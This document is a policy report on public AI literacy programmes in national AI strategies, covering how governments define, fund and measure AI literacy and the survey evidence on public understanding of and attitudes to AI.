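# Public AI literacy programmes in national AI strategies: what governments promise, what they pay for and what it achieves

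## AI literacy, national AI strategies and what "unfunded" means

Public AI literacy programmes are the courses, campaigns and teaching materials through which governments help non-specialists understand artificial intelligence. Governments usually announce them in a national AI strategy, a document that sets a country's priorities for AI and often its spending. The funding is harder to trace than the announcements, and sometimes there is none. In *Conditional Endorsement*, a simulation of how Canadian adults might receive such a strategy, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) note that governments tend to promise public skills in broad terms and rarely specify how they will deliver them. To judge such a promise, a reader needs to know what the government plans to teach, to whom, and what would count as funding it.

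### What AI literacy covers

AI literacy is the ability to recognise AI, understand roughly how it works and fails, use it, judge its output and form a view on its risks and benefits. Most academic definitions go back to *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which describes a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and in their jobs. Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls, to find out what experts think non-technical learners should know and what those learners already believe.

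Long and Magerko arrived at 17 competencies. Several are plain knowledge, such as telling which technologies use AI or knowing that computers often learn from data, including the user's own. Others call for judgement. Competency 5 is the ability to identify which problems AI handles well and badly, and to decide from that when to use it and when to rely on human skill. Competency 16 is the ability to describe different views on issues such as privacy, employment, bias and accountability. None of the 17 requires writing code, since Long and Magerko argue that most people who meet AI in daily life will never need to program it. They do treat digital literacy, the ability to use a computer, as a prerequisite, so a government whose adults lack it has to pay for that first. Some of their examples are out of date. In 2020 they listed creativity and knowledge transfer among the tasks that people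 mostly do better than machines, and a course that taught competency 5 from that list today would mislead its students.

A year later Ng and colleagues reviewed the literature and sorted AI literacy into four aspects, which *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026) lists as knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and understanding the ethical issues. It is easier to check a syllabus against four aspects than against 17 competencies. Most people will never create AI, and the definition above leaves it out.

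Researchers define AI literacy differently, and the definition affects what a government can claim to have taught. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) restricts the term to foundational abilities, from recognising AI to applying it, and classes critical evaluation as an advanced competency. A ministry using this narrower definition could teach people to write instructions for a chatbot and report that it had made them AI-literate. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) literacy for teaching and learning* (2026) distinguishes learning about AI from learning with it and includes both in the term.

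### Using a chatbot and knowing when to doubt it

Medical questions show why judgement belongs in the definition of AI literacy. In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly all who use chatbots this way said they find the information helpful (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

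Finding an answer helpful is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name possible causes of the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or to a control group that could use whatever it normally would, mostly an internet search. Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. Chatbot users and the control group scored about the same on choosing what to do.

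Participants had trouble both using the tool and judging its answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final lists, so people had barely filtered the suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is roughly competency 5 in practice.

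Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from a chatbot to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Skill at typing questions could not explain the difference. The person who got the bad advice needed to know that a chatbot can give opposite answers to the same question, and that a doctor should decide what to do about symptoms like these.

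Bean and colleagues tested older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, 107 of 110 chatbot answers to questions about blood vessels and surgery got the top score for agreement with medical guidelines, although readers had limited means of checking them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that advice on high-risk respiratory cases was not urgent enough in 8% of cases for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22% for Grok 4.1. OpenAI's consumer health tool did worse in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, though it handled classic ones such as stroke correctly. None of the three studies had real patients using the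 chatbots. People also find it harder to learn from experience to doubt a tool that is mostly reliable, because a long run of good answers doesn't warn them that a bad one is coming.

Closer reading may not help much either. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' own. If people cannot spot the error in the text, they have to decide when to doubt an answer by considering how much harm it would do if wrong and who could check it. Few people seem to have that habit. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 63 chatbot users, of whom 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines. The sample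 is small, and none of these studies included any teaching, so they don't show whether a course would teach people the habit.

### Four activities under one promise

When a government promises "AI skills" it may mean any of four activities, and they serve different people.

A public awareness campaign sends short messages by broadcast, internet or post, with no course attached. It is for everyone, including people who would never enrol in a course. It can make one simple point, such as "ask a pharmacist before you act on a chatbot's advice", but it cannot give people practice in judging an answer.

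A literacy course is structured teaching about AI for non-specialists. The best-known early example is Finland's Elements of AI, a ten-hour online course from the University of Helsinki. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes it as an attempt to educate the entire population, including the elderly, in what Finland's strategy called a "civic competence". The course's initial target was 1% of the population, and it drew more than 100,000 participants, or over 2%.

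Workforce training teaches people to use AI tools in their jobs. It benefits employees directly and their employers indirectly. Retired people get nothing from it, and a clerk who learns the office drafting tool may learn nothing about when to distrust an AI tool's medical answer at home. Specialist education means degrees, fellowships and research posts for the small number of people who will build or study AI systems.

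Written accounts of policy easily mix these together. Galindo and colleagues cover retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, lifelong learning, postgraduate loans and incentives for top researchers within two paragraphs of their account of skills policies. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) puts free literacy training for all, teacher training, and jobs and placements for young people in one list of outcomes. Anyone who adds up a government's "AI skills" spending without sorting it first may count a professor's salary as spending on public education.

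### What a national AI strategy is, and why it rarely binds anyone to spend

Canada published the world's first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A typical strategy sets out plans for research, data, computing power, business use, regulation and skills, and names a ministry or a new office to co-ordinate the work.

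Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, called the Canadian strategy the "first fully-funded strategy of its kind". The Government of Canada's page for the *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists what C$125 million paid for in the first phase: research chairs to attract and keep leading academics, support for three AI institutes, and national research and training programmes under the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). This funding went to specialists, and the list includes no course for the general public. A strategy can therefore be fully funded without paying for any public education.

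The C$125 million came through the 2017 federal budget, and strategies and budgets are usually separate in this way. A strategy is normally a statement of government policy. The legislature does not vote on it as law, courts do not enforce it, and the next government can drop it. Whatever a strategy contains, departments in Canada and the United Kingdom need Parliament's approval for their spending. Stanford HAI warns that its count of strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress". Galindo and colleagues found that annual budget allocations were not always explicit even for AI research, which governments tend to fund most readily.

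### Four states of funding

A funded commitment is a promise with a stated amount, a source of money, a period and a responsible body. The first phase of Canada's AI strategy meets all four conditions, with C$125 million from Budget 2017 for 2017 to 2022 and CIFAR as the responsible body. Many promises meet only one or two, and critics call them "unfunded", a word that covers quite different situations.

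Suppose a ministry spends 50 million a year on adult education and promises a public AI course that costs 5 million a year to run. The promise can be in any of these states:

| State | Ministry's adult education budget | Left for its other courses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money: spending added because of the commitment | 55 million | 50 million | Taxpayers, through a larger budget |
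| Repurposed money: existing budgets redirected to it | 50 million | 45 million | Learners on the courses that shrink |
| In-kind provision: courses, tools or staff time supplied free | 50 million | 50 million | The supplier, usually a company |
| No money | 50 million | 50 million | Nobody, and the course may never appear |

Strictly, a promise is unfunded when the state sets aside neither new nor repurposed money for it. A promise that relies entirely on a company's free course is therefore unfunded, even though people may learn from the course and officials will spend some time choosing and publicising it. A promise that draws on repurposed money is funded, though critics can fairly object that the money is not new and came from another programme.

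Official wording often does not make clear whether a programme received new money. Galindo and colleagues record that the American strategy devoted at least US$200 million a year in grants to computer science and to science and technology education, including teacher training. That description does not show whether the grants were additional or a relabelling of money the government would have spent anyway. To find out, one would have to compare the budgets before and after the strategy.

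### Authorising and appropriating in the United States

In the United States, a law can create a programme without funding it, because Congress normally deals with a programme and its money in separate legislation. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains the two steps. An authorisation is a law that gives an agency the authority to act. It can create a programme, set its rules and name a sum that Congress may later provide, but it supplies no money. An appropriation is the law that lets the agency enter into commitments and make payments from the Treasury, for specified purposes and usually for a specified period.

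Suppose an act directs a federal department to run a national AI literacy course and declares that US$100 million a year is "authorized to be appropriated" for it. The department would not yet have any money to spend on the course, although news reports would probably call it a US$100 million programme. Congress may later appropriate the full sum, a smaller one or none, even if the act authorises "not less than" a given amount. Without an appropriation for the course, the department may not pay for it with funds that Congress provided for other purposes, unless a law provides otherwise. It would still be legally required to run the course, even if it had no means to do so.

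Congress can also appropriate money for a programme it never authorised, and the agency can generally spend it. House rules have separated authorisation from appropriation since 1837 and Senate rules since 1850, but the Constitution requires only that spending follow an appropriation. The appropriation is therefore the document to check for funding. Presidential plans are further removed from funding, because under House rules an executive order does not by itself count as an authorisation.

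### The order of the steps

The work goes best in the same order for a ministry official, an auditor or a campaigner. The first step is to measure what people understand, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline after the teaching has begun. The second is to decide whether the state should pay at all, since people also learn from employers, from companies and from using the tools. If it should, the next step is to check the promise for its amount, source, period and responsible body, then trace the money to actual spending and divide that by the number of people served. Choosing what to teach, to whom and through which channel, and on what terms to accept courses from AI companies, makes sense only once the real budget is known. The last step is to test whether participants can do something they could not do before, which requires the baseline from the first step.

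## What the public understands about AI, and how to measure it

A government that wants to teach the public about AI first needs to know what people already understand. Most can draw on opinion polls, but few poll questions test understanding. In its 2026 strategy, the Canadian government supports its case for literacy training by citing an international ranking that puts Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy. The ranking is based on self-reports. On the survey questions that had right answers, Canadians scored about average.

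### Awareness, attitudes and knowledge

Surveys measure three things. Awareness questions show whether people have heard of AI or encountered it, for example "Have you heard of ChatGPT?"

Attitude questions are about feelings and expectations and have no right answer. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

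Knowledge questions have a right answer. For example, social media platforms rely on AI, so a person who says they don't is wrong.

Testing people takes time, so many pollsters ask them to rate their own knowledge instead, with questions such as "To what extent do you feel you know about AI?" This self-reported knowledge is a measure of confidence. Someone who has read ten good books about AI and someone who has had ten chats with a chatbot can both answer "to a large extent".

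### The 47-country study

The ranking in Canada's strategy comes from a study by the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG, which paid part of the cost. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. They had run earlier rounds in Australia in 2020, in five countries in 2021 and in 17 countries in 2022. The Canadian figures were about a year and a half old when the government published its strategy in June 2026, and the university's page for the study still presented the 2025 edition that month.

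The researchers measured literacy in three ways, all self-reported. They asked whether people had taken a university-level course related to AI, had training at work, or had "formal or informal" training elsewhere. Across all countries, 39% had done at least one of these. The figure counts both computer science degrees and informal sessions outside work, so it doesn't measure how many people have taken anything like a literacy course.

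They then asked four questions about knowledge, including whether people felt informed about how AI is used. Almost half (48%) rated their knowledge as low, 31% as moderate and 21% as high. The last four statements were about skill, which the researchers call efficacy. Of those surveyed, 60% said they could use AI effectively, and 55% said they could evaluate the accuracy of its answers. In the same survey, two in three employees admitted relying on AI output at work without evaluating it.

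Canada scored low on each measure. Of 1,025 Canadians surveyed, 24% had AI training, 38% rated their AI knowledge as moderate or high (52% globally) and 47% said they could use AI effectively. KPMG (2025) ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on training and literacy (28th of the 30 advanced economies) and 42nd of 47 on trust in AI systems. The trust rank reflects attitudes, with 34% of Canadians willing to trust AI compared with 46% of people globally.

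Canada's rank of 44th is imprecise. On training alone, Canada ties at 24% with Australia, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. Thirty-six countries are above this group and four below it, which would place Canada somewhere between 37th and 43rd. The published rank must therefore also reflect the answers on knowledge and skill, but KPMG does not explain in its announcement how it combined them. Chance could also explain some of the differences between countries. With about 1,000 people surveyed in each, two countries with the same true rate could differ by nearly four percentage points, and the United Kingdom (27%) and Japan (21%) are both within that distance of Canada.

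Sampling also affects the results of the highest-ranked countries. Nigeria came first, with 71% trained, and India was among the leaders with 64%. But 78% of the Nigerian respondents and 87% of the Indian ones had a degree, because online panels in emerging economies attract people who are better educated, younger and more urban than the general population. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern between countries after adjusting for age and education. That adjustment cannot make up for the absence of people who are not online, and they are the people a public literacy programme most needs to know about.

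Canada was still below the global average on all three measures, and a campaigner can fairly say so. "Fewer Canadians than average report any AI training" is a safer claim than "Canada is 44th in the world for AI literacy".

### Scores against self-ratings

Gillespie and colleagues also tested whether people knew that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants all use AI. On average, 36% of answers were wrong or unsure, which the researchers call "unaware". Respondents did worst on social media. Although 90% used it, 47% did not know that it involves AI.

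For 17 countries, the researchers could compare these results with those from 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The table shows some of these countries. Self-rated knowledge is on a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher worry score means more worry.

| Country | Self-rated knowledge, 2022 and 2024 | Share unaware that the technologies use AI | Worry about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.5, 3.0 | 26%, 27% | 2.6, 3.2 |
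| Canada | 2.3, 2.3 | 35%, 33% | 2.8, 3.1 |
| Estonia | 2.1, 2.8 | 34%, 36% | 2.2, 2.8 |
| Germany | 2.5, 2.5 | 40%, 41% | 2.8, 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2, 2.3 | 36%, 35% | 2.6, 2.9 |
| United States | 2.4, 2.5 | 41%, 33% | 2.6, 3.0 |
| Average of 17 countries | 2.6, 2.6 | 33%, 35% | 2.6, 3.0 |

Canadians rated their knowledge below average but scored slightly above average on the test. Estonians and Brazilians became much more confident over two years, but their scores did not improve. In Estonia, the share of people who rated their knowledge as moderate or high rose from 26% to 50%, so a minister relying on self-ratings could have wrongly claimed that public understanding of AI had nearly doubled.

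Many people without training feel capable of using AI, probably in part because the tools are easy to use, as Gillespie and colleagues suggest. Anyone can type a request in ordinary language and get a fluent answer. Getting an answer makes people feel skilled, even though nothing in the exchange shows whether the answer was right. People also compare themselves with those around them, so someone who uses a chatbot daily among friends who never do may feel like an expert.

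People's confidence also differs from their ability in other subjects. The OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies tests adults aged 16 to 65 on literacy, numeracy and problem solving, but not AI. It then asks them to estimate, in five bands, what share of the questions they got right. Das and colleagues analysed the answers of 10,455 Canadians and found that 69% put themselves in the top two bands, claiming at least three-fifths correct.

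Adults who scored one standard deviation higher on measured skill (roughly the distance from the middle of the population to the top sixth) had about four times the odds of choosing a higher band. But adults with similar scores chose a range of neighbouring bands.

When rating their own skills, women had about half the odds of equally skilled men of choosing a higher band. Das and colleagues counted adults as over-confident if they were among the tenth who overrated themselves most for their level of skill. By that measure, 14.6% of men aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree were over-confident, compared with 5.3% of women aged 55 and over who had left school early. The study leaves out the least skilled adults, many of whom never reached the self-rating question. Das and colleagues treat over-confidence only as a stand-in for the risk of trusting AI too much.

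A survey of self-reported AI knowledge can mislead a ministry that compares groups. If men and graduates overrate themselves more than others do, the survey will exaggerate how far ahead they are, and a programme based on it would give too little teaching to confident people who tend not to check AI output.

The right answer to every question in the three-technology test is "yes", so a person who assumes that every modern device contains AI gets full marks. A better version would include technologies that do not need AI, such as a pocket calculator, and count a wrong "yes" as an error. The test also covers only the first part of AI literacy, recognising AI. Someone could pass it and still believe whatever a chatbot tells them about chest pain. The British medical experiment described earlier came closer to testing judgement, because participants had to use a chatbot on problems with known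 answers.

### What people expect from AI

Many people are both optimistic and worried about AI. Gillespie and colleagues report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) that 68% of people across the 47 countries were optimistic and 61% were worried. They also found that 73% had experienced benefits, such as getting things done faster or finding information more easily. In advanced economies, 38% said the benefits outweigh the risks and 37% said the reverse, while in Canada the figures were 32% and 46%.

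The feared harms include privacy loss, misinformation, job loss, inaccurate results, losing skills through dependence, and less contact with other people. Worldwide, 79% were concerned about such harms, and 43% had experienced or seen them. The gap is wider for individual risks in Canada, where KPMG reports that 87% of people were moderately or highly concerned about cybersecurity, the category nearest to scams, and 32% had experienced a problem. For loss of privacy or intellectual property, the figures were 86% and 38%. These gaps do not show that the fears are exaggerated, because people can reasonably worry about harms they have not experienced.

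The harms in that summary do not include loss of control of advanced AI systems, a risk that concerns many AI safety researchers. The closest figure available for Canada is the government's report that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Respondents who agree with that phrase may be thinking of an AI system that escapes human control, of autonomous weapons or of mass unemployment. To find out what the public believes about loss of control, a ministry would have to describe the scenario and ask about it by name.

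American attitudes to AI have been negative for several years. In the latest Pew Research Center survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the 2026 survey, 71% also expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026).

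Pew Research Center (2026) had also surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Of these, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Chatbots were used by 49%, up from 33% two years earlier. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reported these results.

Wording changes these numbers a good deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a neutral middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's poll, but that more people were negative than positive in all five. The direction across several polls is much stronger evidence than a single percentage from one poll.

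Surveys about healthcare show how the description of AI affects the reply. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in the June survey 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Gillespie and colleagues found that healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of their 47 countries, but they had told respondents that doctors use the system to inform their decisions. Yam and colleagues also found that Americans are open to many medical uses as long as a human reviews the result, so the difference between the two surveys may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

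*The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites a British poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI. In the poll, 51% of adults did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with those companies ahead of the public when regulating AI. Carmi and colleagues are critics of the government's training scheme and do not give the poll's sample size or wording, so the figures are a rough guide. The fear about regulation is political, and a course on how language models work would not tell anyone whether it is justified.

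### Whether worry shows ignorance

Officials and companies often assume that people fear AI because they do not understand it. When the 47-country study came out, KPMG's Canadian chief executive, Benjie Thomas, said that low literacy was holding Canadians back from trusting the technology. If that is right, teaching people about AI should make them less afraid of it, and building trust becomes a reason to spend on literacy.

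Some evidence suggests that people who know more about AI view it more favourably. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with more AI training and higher self-rated knowledge used AI more, trusted it more and accepted it more readily. Emerging economies also reported both higher literacy and more trust than advanced ones. In 2024 Pew surveyed American AI experts, who presumably know the most and whom it found mainly through AI conferences. Among them, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Only 39% of the experts predicted fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

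The changes over time show the opposite pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, worry rose in 16 of the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues could compare, while people were using AI more. In Estonia and Brazil, where self-rated knowledge rose most, worry rose by 0.6 points, compared with an average of 0.4. The share of Brazilians who were worried rose from half to three-quarters. Gillespie and colleagues think that using the tools has taught people about their limits as well as their benefits, and that people now think more carefully about whether to trust them.

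Scores on the three-technology test don't distinguish worried countries from calmer ones either. Brazil and Germany had the highest worry scores of the 17 countries in 2024, but 27% of answers in Brazil were in the unaware group, compared with 41% in Germany. Americans' test scores improved the most, while their worry increased by exactly the average amount. These comparisons between countries cannot establish that knowledge makes people worry, because the test is limited and the researchers interviewed different people each time. They do make it unsafe to assume that people worry because they know little about AI.

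Individual people's AI literacy and trust in AI are correlated, but this could have several causes. Learning about AI may reassure people. People who already like AI may be more likely to sign up for training, which would also explain why those who feel knowledgeable are the most eager to learn more. Young people, graduates and high earners report both more literacy and more trust, perhaps because they have benefited more from AI so far. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, so they will agree both that they can use AI and that they trust it.

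The expert figures have a similar problem, since people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to build a career on it. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data, but KPMG's announcement omits this warning. Only an experiment in which researchers teach some people and not others can separate these explanations.

Even taken at face value, the Melbourne data show only a modest role for literacy in trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues modelled the factors associated with trust, and the strongest was confidence in institutions, meaning safeguards, laws and the organisations that develop and use AI. The next strongest was the benefits people expected. KPMG reports that 83% of Canadians would be more willing to trust AI given assurances such as a human's power to override it or accountability when something goes wrong. People who want those assurances may understand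 AI well. A fall in worry is therefore a poor measure of a literacy programme's success, because a good course could make careless users more worried and frightened non-users less worried.

### Measuring a national baseline

A ministry can get a usable baseline by asking the same people about their attitudes to AI, having them rate their own understanding and giving them a test, then publishing the three results separately. The test should cover more than recognising AI. For example, it could show respondents a chatbot's answer that contains a serious error and ask them to choose what to do next, or ask which of several tasks a chatbot does unreliably. Comparing self-ratings with test scores identifies people who are confident but wrong, which neither measure can do alone. The test items need checking against current systems each time the survey is run, because an item about what AI cannot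 do may be out of date within months.

The survey must also reach people who are rarely online. Between October 2016 and June 2024, Pew ran its panel surveys entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to members without internet access at home. It now also asks its questions by telephone. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, surveyed 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025 through a panel run by the polling company Ipsos, and says it chose the panel partly for its digital inclusion. Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) breaks down its results for adults aged 16 and over by age, ethnicity, education and work status, detail that a programme needs to decide whom to teach.

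Sample size limits what a repeated survey can detect. Suppose 35% of people fail a question and a government wants to know whether the share has fallen. With 1,000 people in each round, it can be confident only of changes larger than about four percentage points. With 5,000, the limit is about two points. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) already works at that scale. It surveyed over 5,000 people for the fourth wave of its tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), according to Whittaker's *UK Public attitudes to data and AI survey published by RTAU*. DSIT published that wave in December 2024, so it would give a programme starting now a two-year-old baseline.

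Even a large national survey cannot detect the effect of a small course. Finland's Elements of AI attracted a little over 2% of the population. If every participant had gone from failing a question to passing it, the national score would have risen by about two points, which is too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect. A ministry can use a national survey to find out who needs teaching and what they get wrong, but it has to test the people who took a course of that size to learn whether it taught them anything.

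## Whether the state should pay for public AI education

A survey showing that people misunderstand AI is not enough to justify a public programme, because people also misunderstand pensions and car insurance, and governments mostly leave them to learn about those themselves. A ministry also has to explain why people will not learn enough about AI from their employers, from daily use or from the free courses that AI companies already offer. Supporters of public funding answer that one person's knowledge of AI benefits others, that employers teach only their own staff, and that citizens need some understanding of AI to take part in decisions about it.

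### Benefits to people who never took the course

Matsinhe, in *AI literacy as a Canadian policy imperative*, wants the federal government to treat AI literacy as a public good. To economists, a public good is something, such as street lighting, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that the supplier cannot withhold from people who do not pay. An AI course is not a public good in this sense, because a college can turn away anyone who has not paid. The more accurate term is a positive externality, a benefit to people who had no part in the transaction. The British economist Arthur Pigou used the spread of knowledge as an example of such a benefit, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

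AI education can benefit people who have not had any. A woman who knows that a chatbot can give opposite answers to the same question may stop her father from acting on its advice about chest pain. A club treasurer who knows that software can imitate a voice may refuse to transfer the members' money to a fraudster.

Suppose a short course costs £40 per learner. Each learner thinks it is worth £30, and the learner's family, colleagues and neighbours would together gain another £20. Nobody pays £40 for something worth £30 to them, so the course does not run, although it would have produced £50 of benefit per learner. A subsidy of a little over £10 per learner would make the course worth buying. But if other people would gain only £5, the total benefit is £35, which is less than the course costs, and the state would be wrong to pay. The case for a subsidy therefore depends on how much other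 people benefit, which cannot be worked out from the theory.

People may also underestimate how much a course would benefit them. Someone who wrongly believes they understand AI will not look for teaching, and the survey results from Estonia and Brazil suggest that confidence can grow without any gain in knowledge. This argument doesn't depend on benefits to third parties, but it is more paternalistic, since the state would be overruling people's own view of what a course is worth to them.

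Under either argument, a government could pay a library, a charity or a company to do the teaching. Pigou's reasoning also applies to harm, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* is mostly about charging companies for the costs they impose on others. If a badly designed product causes the harm, the state may do better to make the company pay for it than to teach the public to avoid it.

### People whom employers do not train

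Employers pay for AI training that helps their staff do their jobs, and the American government's advice encourages this. *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, tells employers to match training to the work and to build it into existing programmes instead of setting up standalone courses. An employer who also taught staff to question a chatbot about a rash or a political rumour would bear the whole cost and get little back, especially if the employee then left.

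The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to promote AI literacy among their staff (*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, 2026). Even if every employer complied, pensioners, full-time carers and unemployed people would get no training under this rule.

Programmes that promise wider access can also end up focusing on workers. In January 2026 the British government announced "free AI training for all", but when Carmi and colleagues subscribed to its AI Skills Hub, they found that it concentrated on workers, apparently in particular industries.

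People who are not in work still encounter AI, sometimes without choosing to. *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion* (Du and Turner Lee, 2025), an article from the American think tank the Brookings Institution, points out that organisations use AI to screen CVs and to decide who is eligible for housing and financial services. An unemployed person applying for a flat has as much reason as an office worker to know that AI may have assessed the application.

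### Taking part in decisions about AI

Governments are deciding how to regulate AI and where to use it themselves, and citizens who do not understand it will struggle to influence those decisions. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, argue that the way people in Britain talk about AI concentrates power in an elite and limits public engagement. They want the government to draw up a public education strategy with civil society and technology companies, but one "not dictated by" the companies.

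Citizens have little incentive to learn about AI policy. The American economist Mancur Olson held that most people are "rationally ignorant" about public affairs, because one person's vote or opinion changes so little. A citizen who spends an evening studying AI policy shares any resulting improvement with millions who did not, so better government is another positive externality of AI education.

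Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, looked at whether governments had consulted citizens while writing their national AI strategies. Their study, for the Canadian think tank CIGI, covered 68 countries and the European Union. By October 2022, 43 of these had a strategy, and 18 had tried to engage the public in developing it. For those 18, Aaronson and Zable searched published records and contacted officials to find out:

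- how and when the government consulted people
- what background material it gave them
- whether it tried to reach a broad range of people
- who took part
- whether it used what they said.

Thirteen governments issued an open invitation to comment. Aaronson and Zable say that Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay gave evidence of using the comments. Their summary places all four among the 13, but Germany had consulted only organisations, and they inferred that it used the comments from how much space its strategy gave them. The evidence is firmer for the other three countries.

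Few people took part in the consultations. The United Kingdom received 413 survey responses, Australia 90 submissions, Norway 51 and the United States 46. France had far more, with 1,639 participants making 2,407 contributions. Where Aaronson and Zable could identify the respondents, most had a professional interest. In the British survey, 44% came from industry and 32% from universities. Unaffiliated individuals made up 3.7% of the commenters in Norway and 9% in the United States, or about two and four people respectively.

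The consultations were also hard to take part in. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after the strategy was finished. Most governments relied on websites. The average comment period was about a month, and some governments allowed only two weeks. Aaronson and Zable graded each government on a seven-step scale that runs from informing the public to letting it make the final decision. Seven of the 18 governments did not reach the first step. Chile got furthest, reaching the fifth step by involving people through webinars, regional round tables and a formal consultation. No country reached the sixth step, collaboration.

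Aaronson and Zable conclude that most people need to understand more about AI before they can comment effectively, and that few governments helped them to. This connects public consultation to public education, but the study does not test the connection. They could not determine whether turnout was low because people were uninterested or because governments had barely publicised the consultations. Peru's strategy was already final, so teaching people about AI could not have helped them change it.

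Canada's recent experience suggests that people will comment on AI policy without taking a course first. The Government of Canada received more than 11,000 submissions on its 2026 AI strategy before its national literacy initiative existed. The government does not say how many came from people with no professional stake in AI, or how well informed they were. Education may improve the quality of comments more than it increases their number.

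Organisations can speak for people who lack the time to learn about AI, but many governments leave them out too. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) found that 73 of 135 countries had a national AI policy or an equivalent. Governments consulted civil society organisations on 37 of these and provided for them to have a continuing role in 25. Where neither citizens nor organisations have a way to influence a government's decisions, the democratic argument for AI courses is weak.

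### Workforce training first

Many governments would rather spend the money on workers. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent an AI literacy framework to state workforce agencies, job centres, community colleges and others. The framework is voluntary guidance for training young people, students, teachers, job seekers and workers, and the department presents it as part of the "reindustrialization of America". GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that Megan Baird, a senior official at the department, explained at a conference that "every single employee is going to need some form of AI literacy" for adoption to happen. The framework's first principle of delivery is learning through hands-on use, with trial and error on real tasks, according to Fisher Phillips. On this view, people learn AI by using it, and money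 spent on workers raises output.

Some evidence suggests that people get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed a sample of conversations from one week in February 2026. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. The gap was three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and four when it also allowed for the model, the country and the type of use.

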